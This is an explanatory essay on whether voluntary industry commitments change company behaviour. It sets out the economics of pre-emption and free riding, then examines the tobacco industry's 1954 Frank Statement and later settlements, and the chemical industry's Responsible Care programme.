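# Do voluntary industry commitments work? Evidence from tobacco, chemicals, nuclear power, cars, food, clothing, social media and AI

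## Voluntary commitments: why companies make them and how to tell whether they worked

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes about its conduct without being required to by law. Companies have made such promises about cigarettes, toxic waste, sugar in food, fire safety in garment factories and, more recently, AI. Governments often accept them in place of rules, or while deciding whether to write rules, so it matters whether the promises change what companies do. Most of the theory and methods of measurement come from environmental policy, partly because researchers can measure pollution by weight. In the European Union, the number of new agreements between industries and governments rose from 6 in 1981 to more than 45 in 1995, according to *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998). *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese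 and Nash, 2016) cites a count of perhaps 200 similar government programmes in the United States.

Four kinds of voluntary commitment recur, and they differ mainly in who writes the promise. A single company can make its own pledge, such as an AI company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Rival companies can adopt an industry code together, usually through a trade association, as chemical companies did with their Responsible Care programme. In a negotiated agreement, an industry and a government set a target together, and the government usually agrees not to legislate as long as the industry meets it. In 1996, for example, German industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20% by 2005, and the federal government held back two planned ordinances in return. A government agency can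 also write the terms of a programme and invite any firm to join. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in 1991 with its 33/50 programme, asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995.

### Why companies promise

Saving money and responding to market pressure are two of the three motives that Harrison distinguishes in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*. A factory that recovers a solvent it used to vent into the air saves money, so it would have good reason to do this without any programme. Market pressure comes from customers, investors, lenders, insurers and workers who prefer a cleaner firm. Coglianese and Nash report that companies which join government programmes tend to spend more on advertising than those which stay out, as one would expect if they were trying to attract customers.

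Companies in an industry can also share a reputation. Outsiders seldom know which plants are well run, so one firm's accident hurts its rivals. Andrew King, a management professor at Dartmouth College, and a co-author found that share prices of related chemical companies fell in the days after each accident in the industry, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. A careful firm therefore has a reason to want its careless competitors to prevent accidents.

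The remaining motive is to avoid or postpone regulation. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two thirds of industry respondents named this as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements.

Economists call this pre-emption. If a law would cost a firm $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, its expected cost is $40 million, and the firm should accept any cheaper agreement that removes the threat. The regulator may gain too, because it saves the expense of legislating. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this bargain in a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the working paper's model, a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that suits them both, and the firm generally agrees to larger pollution cuts when a law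 is more likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argued that, because citizens must spend time and money organising before any law can come, firms may volunteer just enough to make organising not worth the trouble. They also found that releases of the 33/50 chemicals fell further in states where environmental groups had more members.

A stronger threat of regulation does not always make an industry volunteer more. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models an industry that first chooses how much pollution to cut voluntarily. A campaign group then decides whether to pay for a push for legislation, which would pass with a known probability. The industry's costs rise with the square of the pollution it removes. Suppose the campaign would cost the group a tenth of what the full law is worth to it. If the law has a 15% chance of passing, the industry can prevent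 the campaign by making a third of the cuts the law would require. This costs 11% of what the law would, less than the 15% the industry would expect to pay if it did nothing. At a 50% chance, it would have to make four fifths of the cuts, at 64% of the cost, so it does better to volunteer nothing and take the risk. At 90%, it does better to volunteer again, this time almost nine tenths of the cuts. An industry's inaction under a moderate threat is therefore consistent with the theory that companies volunteer to pre-empt regulation.

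*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that voluntary programmes offering publicity and technical help may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax.

### Why a firm may break a promise it wants the industry to keep

The bargain is harder to sustain when many firms make the promise together. Suppose regulation would cost each of the twenty equal companies in an industry $100 million. If all twenty honour a common code, the chance of regulation falls by 40 percentage points, which is worth $40 million to each. Compliance costs each company $10 million, so each comes out $30 million ahead.

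A single firm's compliance lowers the chance of regulation by a twentieth of 40 points, or 2 points, which is worth $2 million to that firm. Shirking saves it $10 million and loses it that $2 million, so it comes out $8 million ahead whatever the other nineteen do. Because every firm has the same incentive, the code fails even though they all wanted it to succeed. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from other companies' restraint without paying for any of one's own. A sanction, such as a fine, a lost contract or expulsion from something valuable, removes the incentive to shirk if it costs the shirker at least $8 million. This assumes that every shirker is caught. If inspectors catch only half of them, the sanction has to be at least $16 million.

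With three firms and the other numbers unchanged, each firm's compliance moves the chance by about 13 points, which is worth about $13 million to that firm. Complying costs $10 million, so each firm now does it out of self-interest. With four firms, each would be indifferent between complying and not.

The example assumes that firms are the same size and face the same costs, that each contributes equally to lowering the risk, and that the contributions simply add up. It also assumes that firms decide once, care only about expected profit and gain nothing from compliance apart from the lower risk. In real industries, firms differ in size. A company large enough to account for a quarter of the public's worry would break even on compliance without any sanction, which may be why big firms so often lead these schemes. The contributions also may not simply add up. If a single defection were enough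 to bring the whole 40 points back, defecting would add $40 million to a firm's expected losses, and all twenty firms would comply.

Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003) studies a case between those extremes, in which the industry must meet one collective target. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units, and the government wants to cut the total from 20 to 16. If the firms miss the target, the government taxes emissions at $4 a unit and each firm makes a profit of $64. If both cut 2 units, each makes $96. If one refuses, the other can still meet the target by cutting 4 units alone, which leaves it with $84 and the firm that refused with $100. Each firm would prefer to be the one that refuses, but if its rival has already refused, it will make the whole cut because $84 is better than $64.

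The general version of the model, with many firms, usually has the same outcome. Some firms comply, the rest free-ride, and the industry meets the target. This is wasteful because a few firms make deep, expensive cuts while others make none. In the two-firm case, combined profits before tax are $184, compared with $192 if both firms had cut equally. The result depends heavily on the government being able to measure the industry's total, set an exact target and credibly threaten the tax. Segerson and Miceli, however, find that in industries with several firms, free riding can make an agreement less likely in the first place.

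Governments can also reduce free riding by holding each firm to account separately. Börkey and Lévêque contrast Germany, where agreements bound an industry collectively and failure would lead to a law covering good and bad performers alike, with the Netherlands, where each firm signed its own contract and local authorities wrote the targets into its operating licence. They expected more free riding under the German kind, but acknowledged that the scarce evidence did not support this. German industry beat its targets for phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, though substitutes were available at the same price and consumers were pressing for the change. This is like the twenty-firm example with a compliance cost of almost nothing instead of $10 million.

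Free riders stay outside a scheme or do nothing, but the firms that join can also cause two problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection is the tendency of a benefit to attract the people its provider least wants. If membership of a respected scheme reassures regulators and neighbours, companies with more to hide gain more from joining. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once protected. A member that already enjoys the scheme's good name has less reason to spend money on earning it. Both problems grow worse when nobody checks applicants or expels offenders. The EPA's Performance Track programme recognised its members as environmental leaders and promised them fewer routine inspections. Coglianese and Nash recount that in 2007 the agency's Inspector General found that some of these leaders had more violations and larger toxic releases than the average for their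 sector, and that many had not met their commitments.

### How to judge the effect

The crudest measure compares pollution now with pollution in an earlier baseline year, so the result depends heavily on the year chosen. Canada's ARET programme, a challenge to industry over toxic substances that began in 1994, let each facility pick any year after 1987 as its baseline. By the end of 1998 participants claimed a 67% reduction, but Harrison notes that they had achieved roughly half of it before the programme existed. The measure also ignores any improvement already under way. German industry's energy promise worked out at an improvement of 1.2% a year, so companies could have kept it while improving more slowly than the 1.8% a year they had managed between 1970 and 1993.

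A better comparison is with what would have happened without the commitment, known as the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so researchers usually estimate it from similar firms that did not join. Suppose members of a scheme emitted 1,000 tonnes before it began and 800 tonnes five years later, a cut of 20%. The table gives three possible conclusions about that cut.

| Non-members' change over the same years | Members' expected emissions without the scheme | Apparent effect of the scheme |
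|---|---|---|
| 10% cut | 900 tonnes | 100 tonnes less pollution |
| 20% cut | 800 tonnes | none |
| 30% cut | 700 tonnes | 100 tonnes more pollution |

The results in the middle row could occur if every firm was buying a new filter anyway. Those in the bottom row could come from moral hazard, if members relied on the scheme's reputation and made less effort while outsiders still felt pressure to improve.

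Even then, the table is reliable only if members and non-members were alike to begin with. Companies choose whether to join, so the two groups may differ from the start, a problem known as self-selection. If members were already cutting 10 points faster than everyone else before the scheme started, the apparent success in the top row disappears. Self-selection can also make a useful scheme look harmful, if dirtier companies join and are compared with cleaner outsiders. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing the two groups' trends before the scheme started and by adjusting statistically for company size, past pollution and exposure to regulation.

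The headline result of the 33/50 programme overstates its effect. Releases of the target chemicals fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, beating the goal, but the programme began in 1991 and more than a quarter of the reduction came before that. Measured from 1990, the fall was 47%, part of it at firms that had declined to join. Participants cut their releases by 55% and non-participants by 36%. Applying that 19-point difference to the participants' share of the total gives a reduction equal to 11% of all 1990 releases. Harrison treats even this as an upper limit, because firms already keen to cut releases may have been the ones that joined, and because binding rules were also in force in those years. Two ozone-depleting substances that an international treaty was already phasing out accounted for 27% of the reductions after 1990.

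Statistical studies of the programme disagree. Coglianese and Nash report that Khanna and Damon credited it with cutting releases by about 28% over its first three years, while Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry vanished once she excluded the two ozone-depleting substances. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared 2,034 facilities of participating companies, some of which had made their own commitment and some of which had not, and found no link between commitment and the decline in releases. This is good evidence that a facility's own commitment made little difference, but weaker evidence about the programme as a whole, because a parent company's promise could have led all its facilities to cut releases.

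The result of an evaluation also depends on what the evaluator counts. Many schemes require a procedure, such as a written policy, an audit or a responsible manager, which may not change the outcome. Certification to ISO 14001, an international standard, requires a site to have a system for managing its environmental effects but doesn't limit its emissions. In the most careful study that Coglianese and Nash discuss, certified sites spent on average about a week less in breach of regulations than other sites. Outcome measures can also mislead. The weight of on-site releases that Canadian facilities reported to a national inventory fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998, but Harrison and a colleague found a 9% increase after adjusting for how toxic each substance was.

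The hardest comparison is between a promise and the policy it displaced, and it is often the one that matters most when companies made the promise to forestall a law. Suppose a pledge lowers the chance of regulation from 60% to 20%. The law would cut pollution by 50%, while the pledge would cut it by 20% if every firm keeps it and no law passes. The expected cut is 30% without the pledge and 26% with it, so the public loses slightly even though the companies did all they promised. If the law would have cut pollution by only 30%, the pledge would have been better for the public, with an expected cut of 22% instead of 18%. Evaluators can rarely put firm numbers on a law that never passed, and the nearest substitute is usually a place or product for which some government did legislate.

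## Tobacco: the 1954 promise to smokers and what followed

On 4 January 1954 American cigarette companies made a promise to their customers in a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people, about one American in four. Researchers had recently reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, and the companies wanted to calm the resulting alarm. Their conduct over the next seventy years is unusually well documented, because lawsuits eventually forced them to publish their internal papers.

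### What the companies promised and what they knew

Fourteen organisations signed the advertisement, according to the full text in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*. Nine were manufacturers, including American Tobacco, Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds, Lorillard and Brown & Williamson. The other five were associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners. Liggett & Myers was the only large cigarette company that did not sign.

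The signatories said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate closely with public health authorities and to pay jointly for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run the research, with advice from a board of scientists who had no interest in the industry. The companies named no sum or deadline and appointed nobody outside the industry to check on them. They also did not say what they would do if the research showed that cigarettes caused cancer.

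Executives and officials said elsewhere what they would do if cigarettes proved harmful. George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said in a 1954 speech that if the company had any knowledge that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow". Clarence Cook Little, the cancer researcher whom the committee hired as its scientific director, told a television interviewer in 1955 that if a cancer-causing agent were discovered, the committee would publish the finding immediately and efforts to remove the agent would follow.

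The plan had come from a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in mid-December 1953, where the heads of all but one of the major companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* describes two of the firm's memos from that month. In one, staff recorded that the executives wanted an entirely "pro cigarette" campaign. In the other, they called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations". The firm's founder, John Hill, doubted that advertising could solve it, because everyone knows that advertisers are selling something. According to the historian Allan Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (2007), Hill's team concluded that the industry needed to take control of the science itself, and began looking for scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer.

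It is less certain that the executives were lying in January 1954 when they said they believed cigarettes were safe. An industry lawyer later recalled that many officials in 1953 expected the cancer claims to prove false. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who tried the companies, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that scientists did not reach a consensus until 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused disease. But some company scientists were already worried. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer.

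Within a decade, private and public statements about smoking had become very different. In a 1962 internal report, Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He added that the company had left much of its own data unpublished because they concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material it might patent. In 1963 the company wrote to an elementary school teacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease. The company was by then breaking the 1954 promise to cooperate with public health authorities, whatever its executives had believed when they made it.

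### How the research committee prolonged doubt

Hill & Knowlton ran the new committee, according to *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page on TobaccoTactics, a University of Bath website that monitors the industry. The firm treated the research as material for publicity from the start. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted a June 1954 memo in which staff tallied the coverage of Little's first press conference, including the number of radio stations that received the story. Their longer-term plan was to establish the committee in the public mind as "a constructive force in scientific research".

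In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, a speech to a county cancer association, Little (1960) put the committee's grants at about $3.5 million over six years. Very little of this paid for work that could have settled the question. Little testified in a court case the same year that the committee had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that it caused cancer. He considered animal experiments irrelevant to humans, and the committee had paid for no epidemiology, the comparison of disease rates between groups of people. By then epidemiologists had produced some of the strongest evidence against smoking. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee, by then renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding how smoking affects health.

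The grants still helped the companies, because as long as respected scientists were studying the causes of cancer with industry money, executives could tell smokers that an answer was coming and that a verdict would be premature. Reynolds was still making this argument in 1985, in newspaper and magazine advertisements that described the controversy over smoking as open. Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, summarised the strategy in a 1972 memo as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the campaign depended on tying academic scientists to the industry financially, which made the controversy look like a normal scientific disagreement.

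In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the tobacco companies' lawyers argued that the 1954 pledges had not been false when made and that the companies had fulfilled them over the decades of the council's existence. They had a case on procedure, since the committee existed, a well-known scientist directed it, a board advised it, and the grants went out every year. However, the companies had chosen the board's members and picked nobody known to favour the view that cigarettes caused disease. Their record on outcomes was worse, since the council never acknowledged in four decades that smoking caused cancer, although the vast majority of the scientists it funded believed that smoking was responsible for a wide range of serious diseases.

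Nobody can say exactly how many people kept smoking because of the campaign. In a January 1954 Gallup poll, 41% of Americans said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999, 92% did. The companies therefore did not stop the public from learning this, though they may have delayed it. In a 1970 study for Reynolds, 68% of smokers agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or didn't know. There was no similar country without a Frank Statement to compare with the United States, so researchers cannot use these figures to separate the campaign's effect from smokers' own reluctance to believe bad news.

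### The 1964 advertising code

The Surgeon General's report made regulation much more likely, and within months nine manufacturers had agreed on a Cigarette Advertising Code. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis, traces the code back to the smoking scare of 1953. *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) lists the code's stated aims, which were to prohibit fraudulent health claims and advertising directed at young people, and to have an administrative office screen cigarette advertisements before publication and monitor them afterwards. On paper this was a much stronger commitment than the Frank Statement, because it had specific rules and an office to apply them.

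The code did not hold off legislation for long. Congress required a health warning on cigarette packs in 1965 and banned cigarette commercials from television and radio from 1971. Richards and colleagues describe how the industry still used the code's existence to argue against further regulation for more than thirty years. The most authoritative assessment of the code's main promise is Kessler's judgment, in which she found that the companies had marketed cigarettes to children for decades, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

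British companies made similar voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a review of how the industry dealt with governments, cites a 1989 planning document written for a major tobacco company in Britain. The document indicates that companies knew the agreements were ineffective and promoted them to pre-empt binding rules and gain access to ministers. After the industry agreed to restrict marketing that reached children, researchers found that British children still saw a great deal of it.

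A former staff economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, objected to restraint of this kind for the opposite reason. In an article published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, he argued that when cigarette advertising was less regulated, small firms often attacked larger rivals over health, which informed smokers and hurt the whole industry. In 1959 the head of the FTC and several company presidents agreed to drop tar and nicotine figures from advertisements, which ended one round of this competition. A joint promise can therefore protect an industry from damaging claims by its own members. But competing companies also often gave smokers false reassurance. In 1943 Philip Morris advertised its cigarettes as "scientifically proved less irritating to the nose and throat", and the filtered and low-tar brands that companies later sold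 as milder led many smokers to puff harder or smoke more.

### Exposure and the 1998 settlement

The industry's position collapsed in about four years. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a congressional subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Around the same time, journalists and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received thousands of pages of internal Brown & Williamson papers that a paralegal had secretly copied. The first academic studies based on the papers, published in 1995, included evidence that company staff had long considered nicotine addictive.

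States also began suing the companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies had usually told juries that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it, but this defense was weaker against states that had paid the hospital bills. The lawsuits forced the companies to hand over internal documents, which later became a public archive and severely damaged the industry's credibility, according to *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens*, a commentary on how other industries use similar methods.

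Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest manufacturers, who agreed to pay $206 billion (CSP Daily News). The companies agreed not to target young people and gave up cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising. They closed the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, paid for a new foundation to campaign against smoking, and had to keep their litigation documents open to the public. In return, the states dropped their claims. These terms resembled some of the old voluntary promises, but a state could now take a company to court for breaking them.

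The settlement was a partial correction, a change that repairs the exposed fault but leaves in place the incentive that caused it. Companies still profited from every new smoker. The states also gained an interest in the industry's survival, because the annual payments they receive fall when cigarette sales fall. Few states have spent as much on tobacco control as the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends, according to the National Cancer Institute (2020).

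### A test of company-funded prevention

Philip Morris and Lorillard began their own television campaigns against youth smoking in 1998. Some advertisements were aimed at teenagers, and others urged parents to talk to their children about smoking. These campaigns are a good test of a voluntary programme because researchers could measure which teenagers saw the advertisements and whether they smoked.

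Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising*, used television ratings from 75 US media markets to estimate how often the average teenager in each market had seen tobacco companies' smoking prevention advertisements. They matched these estimates to a national school survey of 103,172 students between 1999 and 2002, and adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising. They found little relation between how often teenagers saw the advertisements aimed at them and what they thought or did.

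Among older students, in grades 10 and 12, each additional advertisement aimed at parents that a student had seen over four months was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days (95% confidence interval 4% to 19%). If 20% of students smoked to begin with, 12% higher odds would mean a share of about 22%. Students who had seen more of these advertisements were also more likely to approve of smoking and to intend to smoke, and less likely to think it harmful.

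This was not an experiment, so if the companies bought more airtime where teenage smoking was already rising, that could produce the same pattern, and the researchers' adjustments might not remove it completely. The evidence that the campaigns failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed the same young people over time. Those who remembered Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign became more likely to say they would smoke soon, but were no more likely to start. Those who remembered "truth", the campaign run by the foundation that the 1998 settlement created, were less likely to start. However, one of the researchers worked for that foundation, and teenagers who remember a campaign may differ from those who don't.

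The companies' stated aim may explain part of the difference. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* reports that the director of Philip Morris's prevention programmes admitted at a trial that the aim was to delay smoking until the age of 18, whereas public health campaigns try to persuade people never to start. Wakefield, McLeod and Perry (2006), in *Stay away from them until you're old enough to make a decision*, found the same idea in company testimony from 29 court cases between 1992 and 2002. According to *Harmful Marketing*, a review of marketing as a cause of ill health, an earlier industry campaign aimed at parents ran in states that were considering limits on marketing to the young, to reassure politicians that they didn't need to act.

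### The 2006 judgment and the corrective statements

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written mainly to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. According to CNNMoney (2006), she dated the conspiracy to the Plaza Hotel meeting. She cleared only Liggett, the smallest defendant. Many of the best-known internal documents could be misleading because lawyers suing the companies had picked them out to incriminate, but the defendants had a full trial in which to put them in context. The record also had gaps. According to a Justice Department summary of the case, Kessler had penalised Philip Morris in 2004 for destroying evidence and found eleven senior executives and officers at fault.

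The penalties were small. The government had originally sought $280 billion in past profits, but in February 2005 an appeals court ruled that civil RICO cases could only prevent future fraud, not punish past fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, government lawyers then asked for a $130 billion programme to help smokers quit, and later cut their demands to $14.5 billion. Kessler decided that the appeals ruling prevented her from ordering even that. The companies also argued that the 1998 settlement already prohibited the conduct at issue. Kessler nevertheless banned the words "light" and "mild" from their marketing, ordered them to pay the government's legal costs, and required them to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking.

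Those statements took many years to appear. An appeals court upheld almost all of her order in May 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. The companies kept contesting the wording and placement, so the newspaper and television statements ran only in 2017 and 2018. Signs in shops took longer still. NACS, the convenience store association, had itself fought them for 17 years, according to its *In-Store Signage Settlement*.

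A final order resolved the dispute, according to the Justice Department's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements*. The signs had to stay up from 1 October 2023 to 30 June 2025 in about 195,500 stores, roughly two thirds of the country's cigarette retailers, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group that took part in the case. Auditors checked the displays, the public could report missing signs, and retailers who ignored warnings faced consequences. The signs went up almost seventy years after the Frank Statement. By then most Americans had long accepted that smoking caused lung cancer, though the messages about light cigarettes may have been new to more of them.

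### Was tobacco a special case?

One could object that tobacco is a poor model for other industries, because the companies had no safe cigarette to switch to. A chemical company that contains a leak or a carmaker that fits better brakes can keep selling its products. Keeping Weissman's promise to stop business if cigarettes proved harmful would have closed Philip Morris. Others also tried and failed to make a safer cigarette. The National Cancer Institute invited the companies to join a working group on a less hazardous cigarette, assuming they wanted to sell one. Kessler found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market.

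The objection explains well why honesty would have cost these companies so much, and it gives a reason not to assume that a carmaker or a food company would behave as badly. But the signatories of the Frank Statement had promised to investigate, not to make a safe cigarette, and their spokesmen added that they would publish what they found. Reynolds could have released Rodgman's data in 1962 without having a safer product to sell. It would have lost customers, but a company in any industry faces a similar choice when its own research threatens its sales. The research committee also had design flaws unrelated to cigarettes. The companies chose its advisers, a public relations firm ran it, and nobody could penalise the companies for ignoring the evidence.

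Sugar companies had already used the same method, setting up a foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported their position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of the industry's internal documents. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director.

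## Chemicals: the Responsible Care programme after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984 a poisonous gas, methyl isocyanate, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, though some estimates reach 20,000. Five years later the main trade association of the American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that every member had to accept. American factories must report their toxic releases to the government each year, so researchers could compare the releases of members and non-members, which would be almost impossible in most industries.

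### Why the industry acted

The programme began in Canada. In the early 1980s Dow Canada found that people within six kilometres of its plants had views about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, report that the Canadian association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but several members balked at signing it. Their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had been careful enough. After Bhopal the association made signing a condition of membership. It also hoped to forestall the kind of regulation that was spreading in the United States.

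American companies had the same problem. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). After Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company also did more damage to the share prices of others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), studied share prices in the five days after each of 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000. An average accident cut the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and by about 1.1% in the five years after it, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion.

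Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, drafted the programme while Congress was debating amendments to the Clean Air Act. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies* that the programme had much in common with the accident-prevention rules that Congress eventually passed.

### What the codes required, and who checked

The association's members ratified the programme in October 1989. They accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergency planning, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and "product stewardship", meaning responsibility for a chemical after it leaves the factory.

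The codes specified what companies had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), only a consultant saw each company's results at first.

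The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had expelled none. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute this partly to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish one another. But a similar association of chemical distributors, under the same law, made outside audits compulsory and ended the membership of nine companies that refused them. Nash explains that the distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. The manufacturers who supplied them were demanding checks, and a single respected audit spared a distributor a separate inspection by every supplier. In the early years, no customer put comparable pressure on the manufacturers. Their association also depended on members' dues, and a company that disliked the rules could leave.

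Oversight did become tighter. From 1994, members could invite a team of industry managers and local residents to review their management systems, though the company owned the report and decided who saw it. About half of members had done so by July 2000. The board gave members until the end of 1999 to put the codes into practice, began contacting companies that lagged, and decided in 2000 to send members a ranking of their performance on some parts of the codes.

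Outsiders still found it hard to get information from member facilities. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 of them with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to disclose. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

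### Members' pollution compared with everyone else's

King and Lenox carried out the first large statistical test. They followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the plants' annual reports to the EPA. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's releases from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction. They counted a company as improving when its plants' scores fell.

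The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. From 1990 they improved more slowly than comparable non-members. The yearly difference was small, about a twentieth of the typical spread between companies, but statistically significant. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with itself over time. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox cautiously concluded that the programme had not made members improve faster, and that there was only weak evidence that it had slowed them down.

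Weighted releases across the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted the attention of campaigners and neighbours to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefit. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

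### The industry's case

The association saw Responsible Care as a way to help companies improve. Its publications said members should move at their own pace as long as they reported continued progress, and its staff contacted slow members to offer help. Terry Yosie, the association's vice-president for the programme, replied to Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes that year and that a new security programme required outside verification. He also said the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind.

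The industry could also point to changes that data on toxic releases don't capture. Nash describes interviews with 16 medium-sized member companies, all of which had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals. A few had stopped using distributors that fell short, and nearly all had become more involved with their neighbours.

In Canada, where outside verification began in 1994, members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while output grew. Companies, officials and environmental advocates agreed, according to Moffet and colleagues, that the programme had made every member cut emissions, when otherwise only a few leading companies might have. Moffet and colleagues also attribute part of the cut to government reporting rules and legal limits. The Canadian association represented almost the whole industry, so there were few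 non-members to compare with its members.

This is a reasonable defence of the programme as a whole, particularly of its codes on distribution and community relations. It is less convincing on pollution, where the American data do allow a comparison and members did no better than non-members.

### Correcting for who joined

The main weakness of the King and Lenox study is self-selection. If companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

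The researchers looked for what economists call an instrument, something that would push a company towards joining without directly changing how much a particular plant polluted. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the code now costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. Joining enrols all its plants, including one in Louisiana, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up there. The researchers can therefore compare plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure. Any difference should come from the programme rather than from the kind of company that joins.

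This method works only for companies with more than one plant, so for the full sample the researchers used two other facts about the owner: whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in its line of business.

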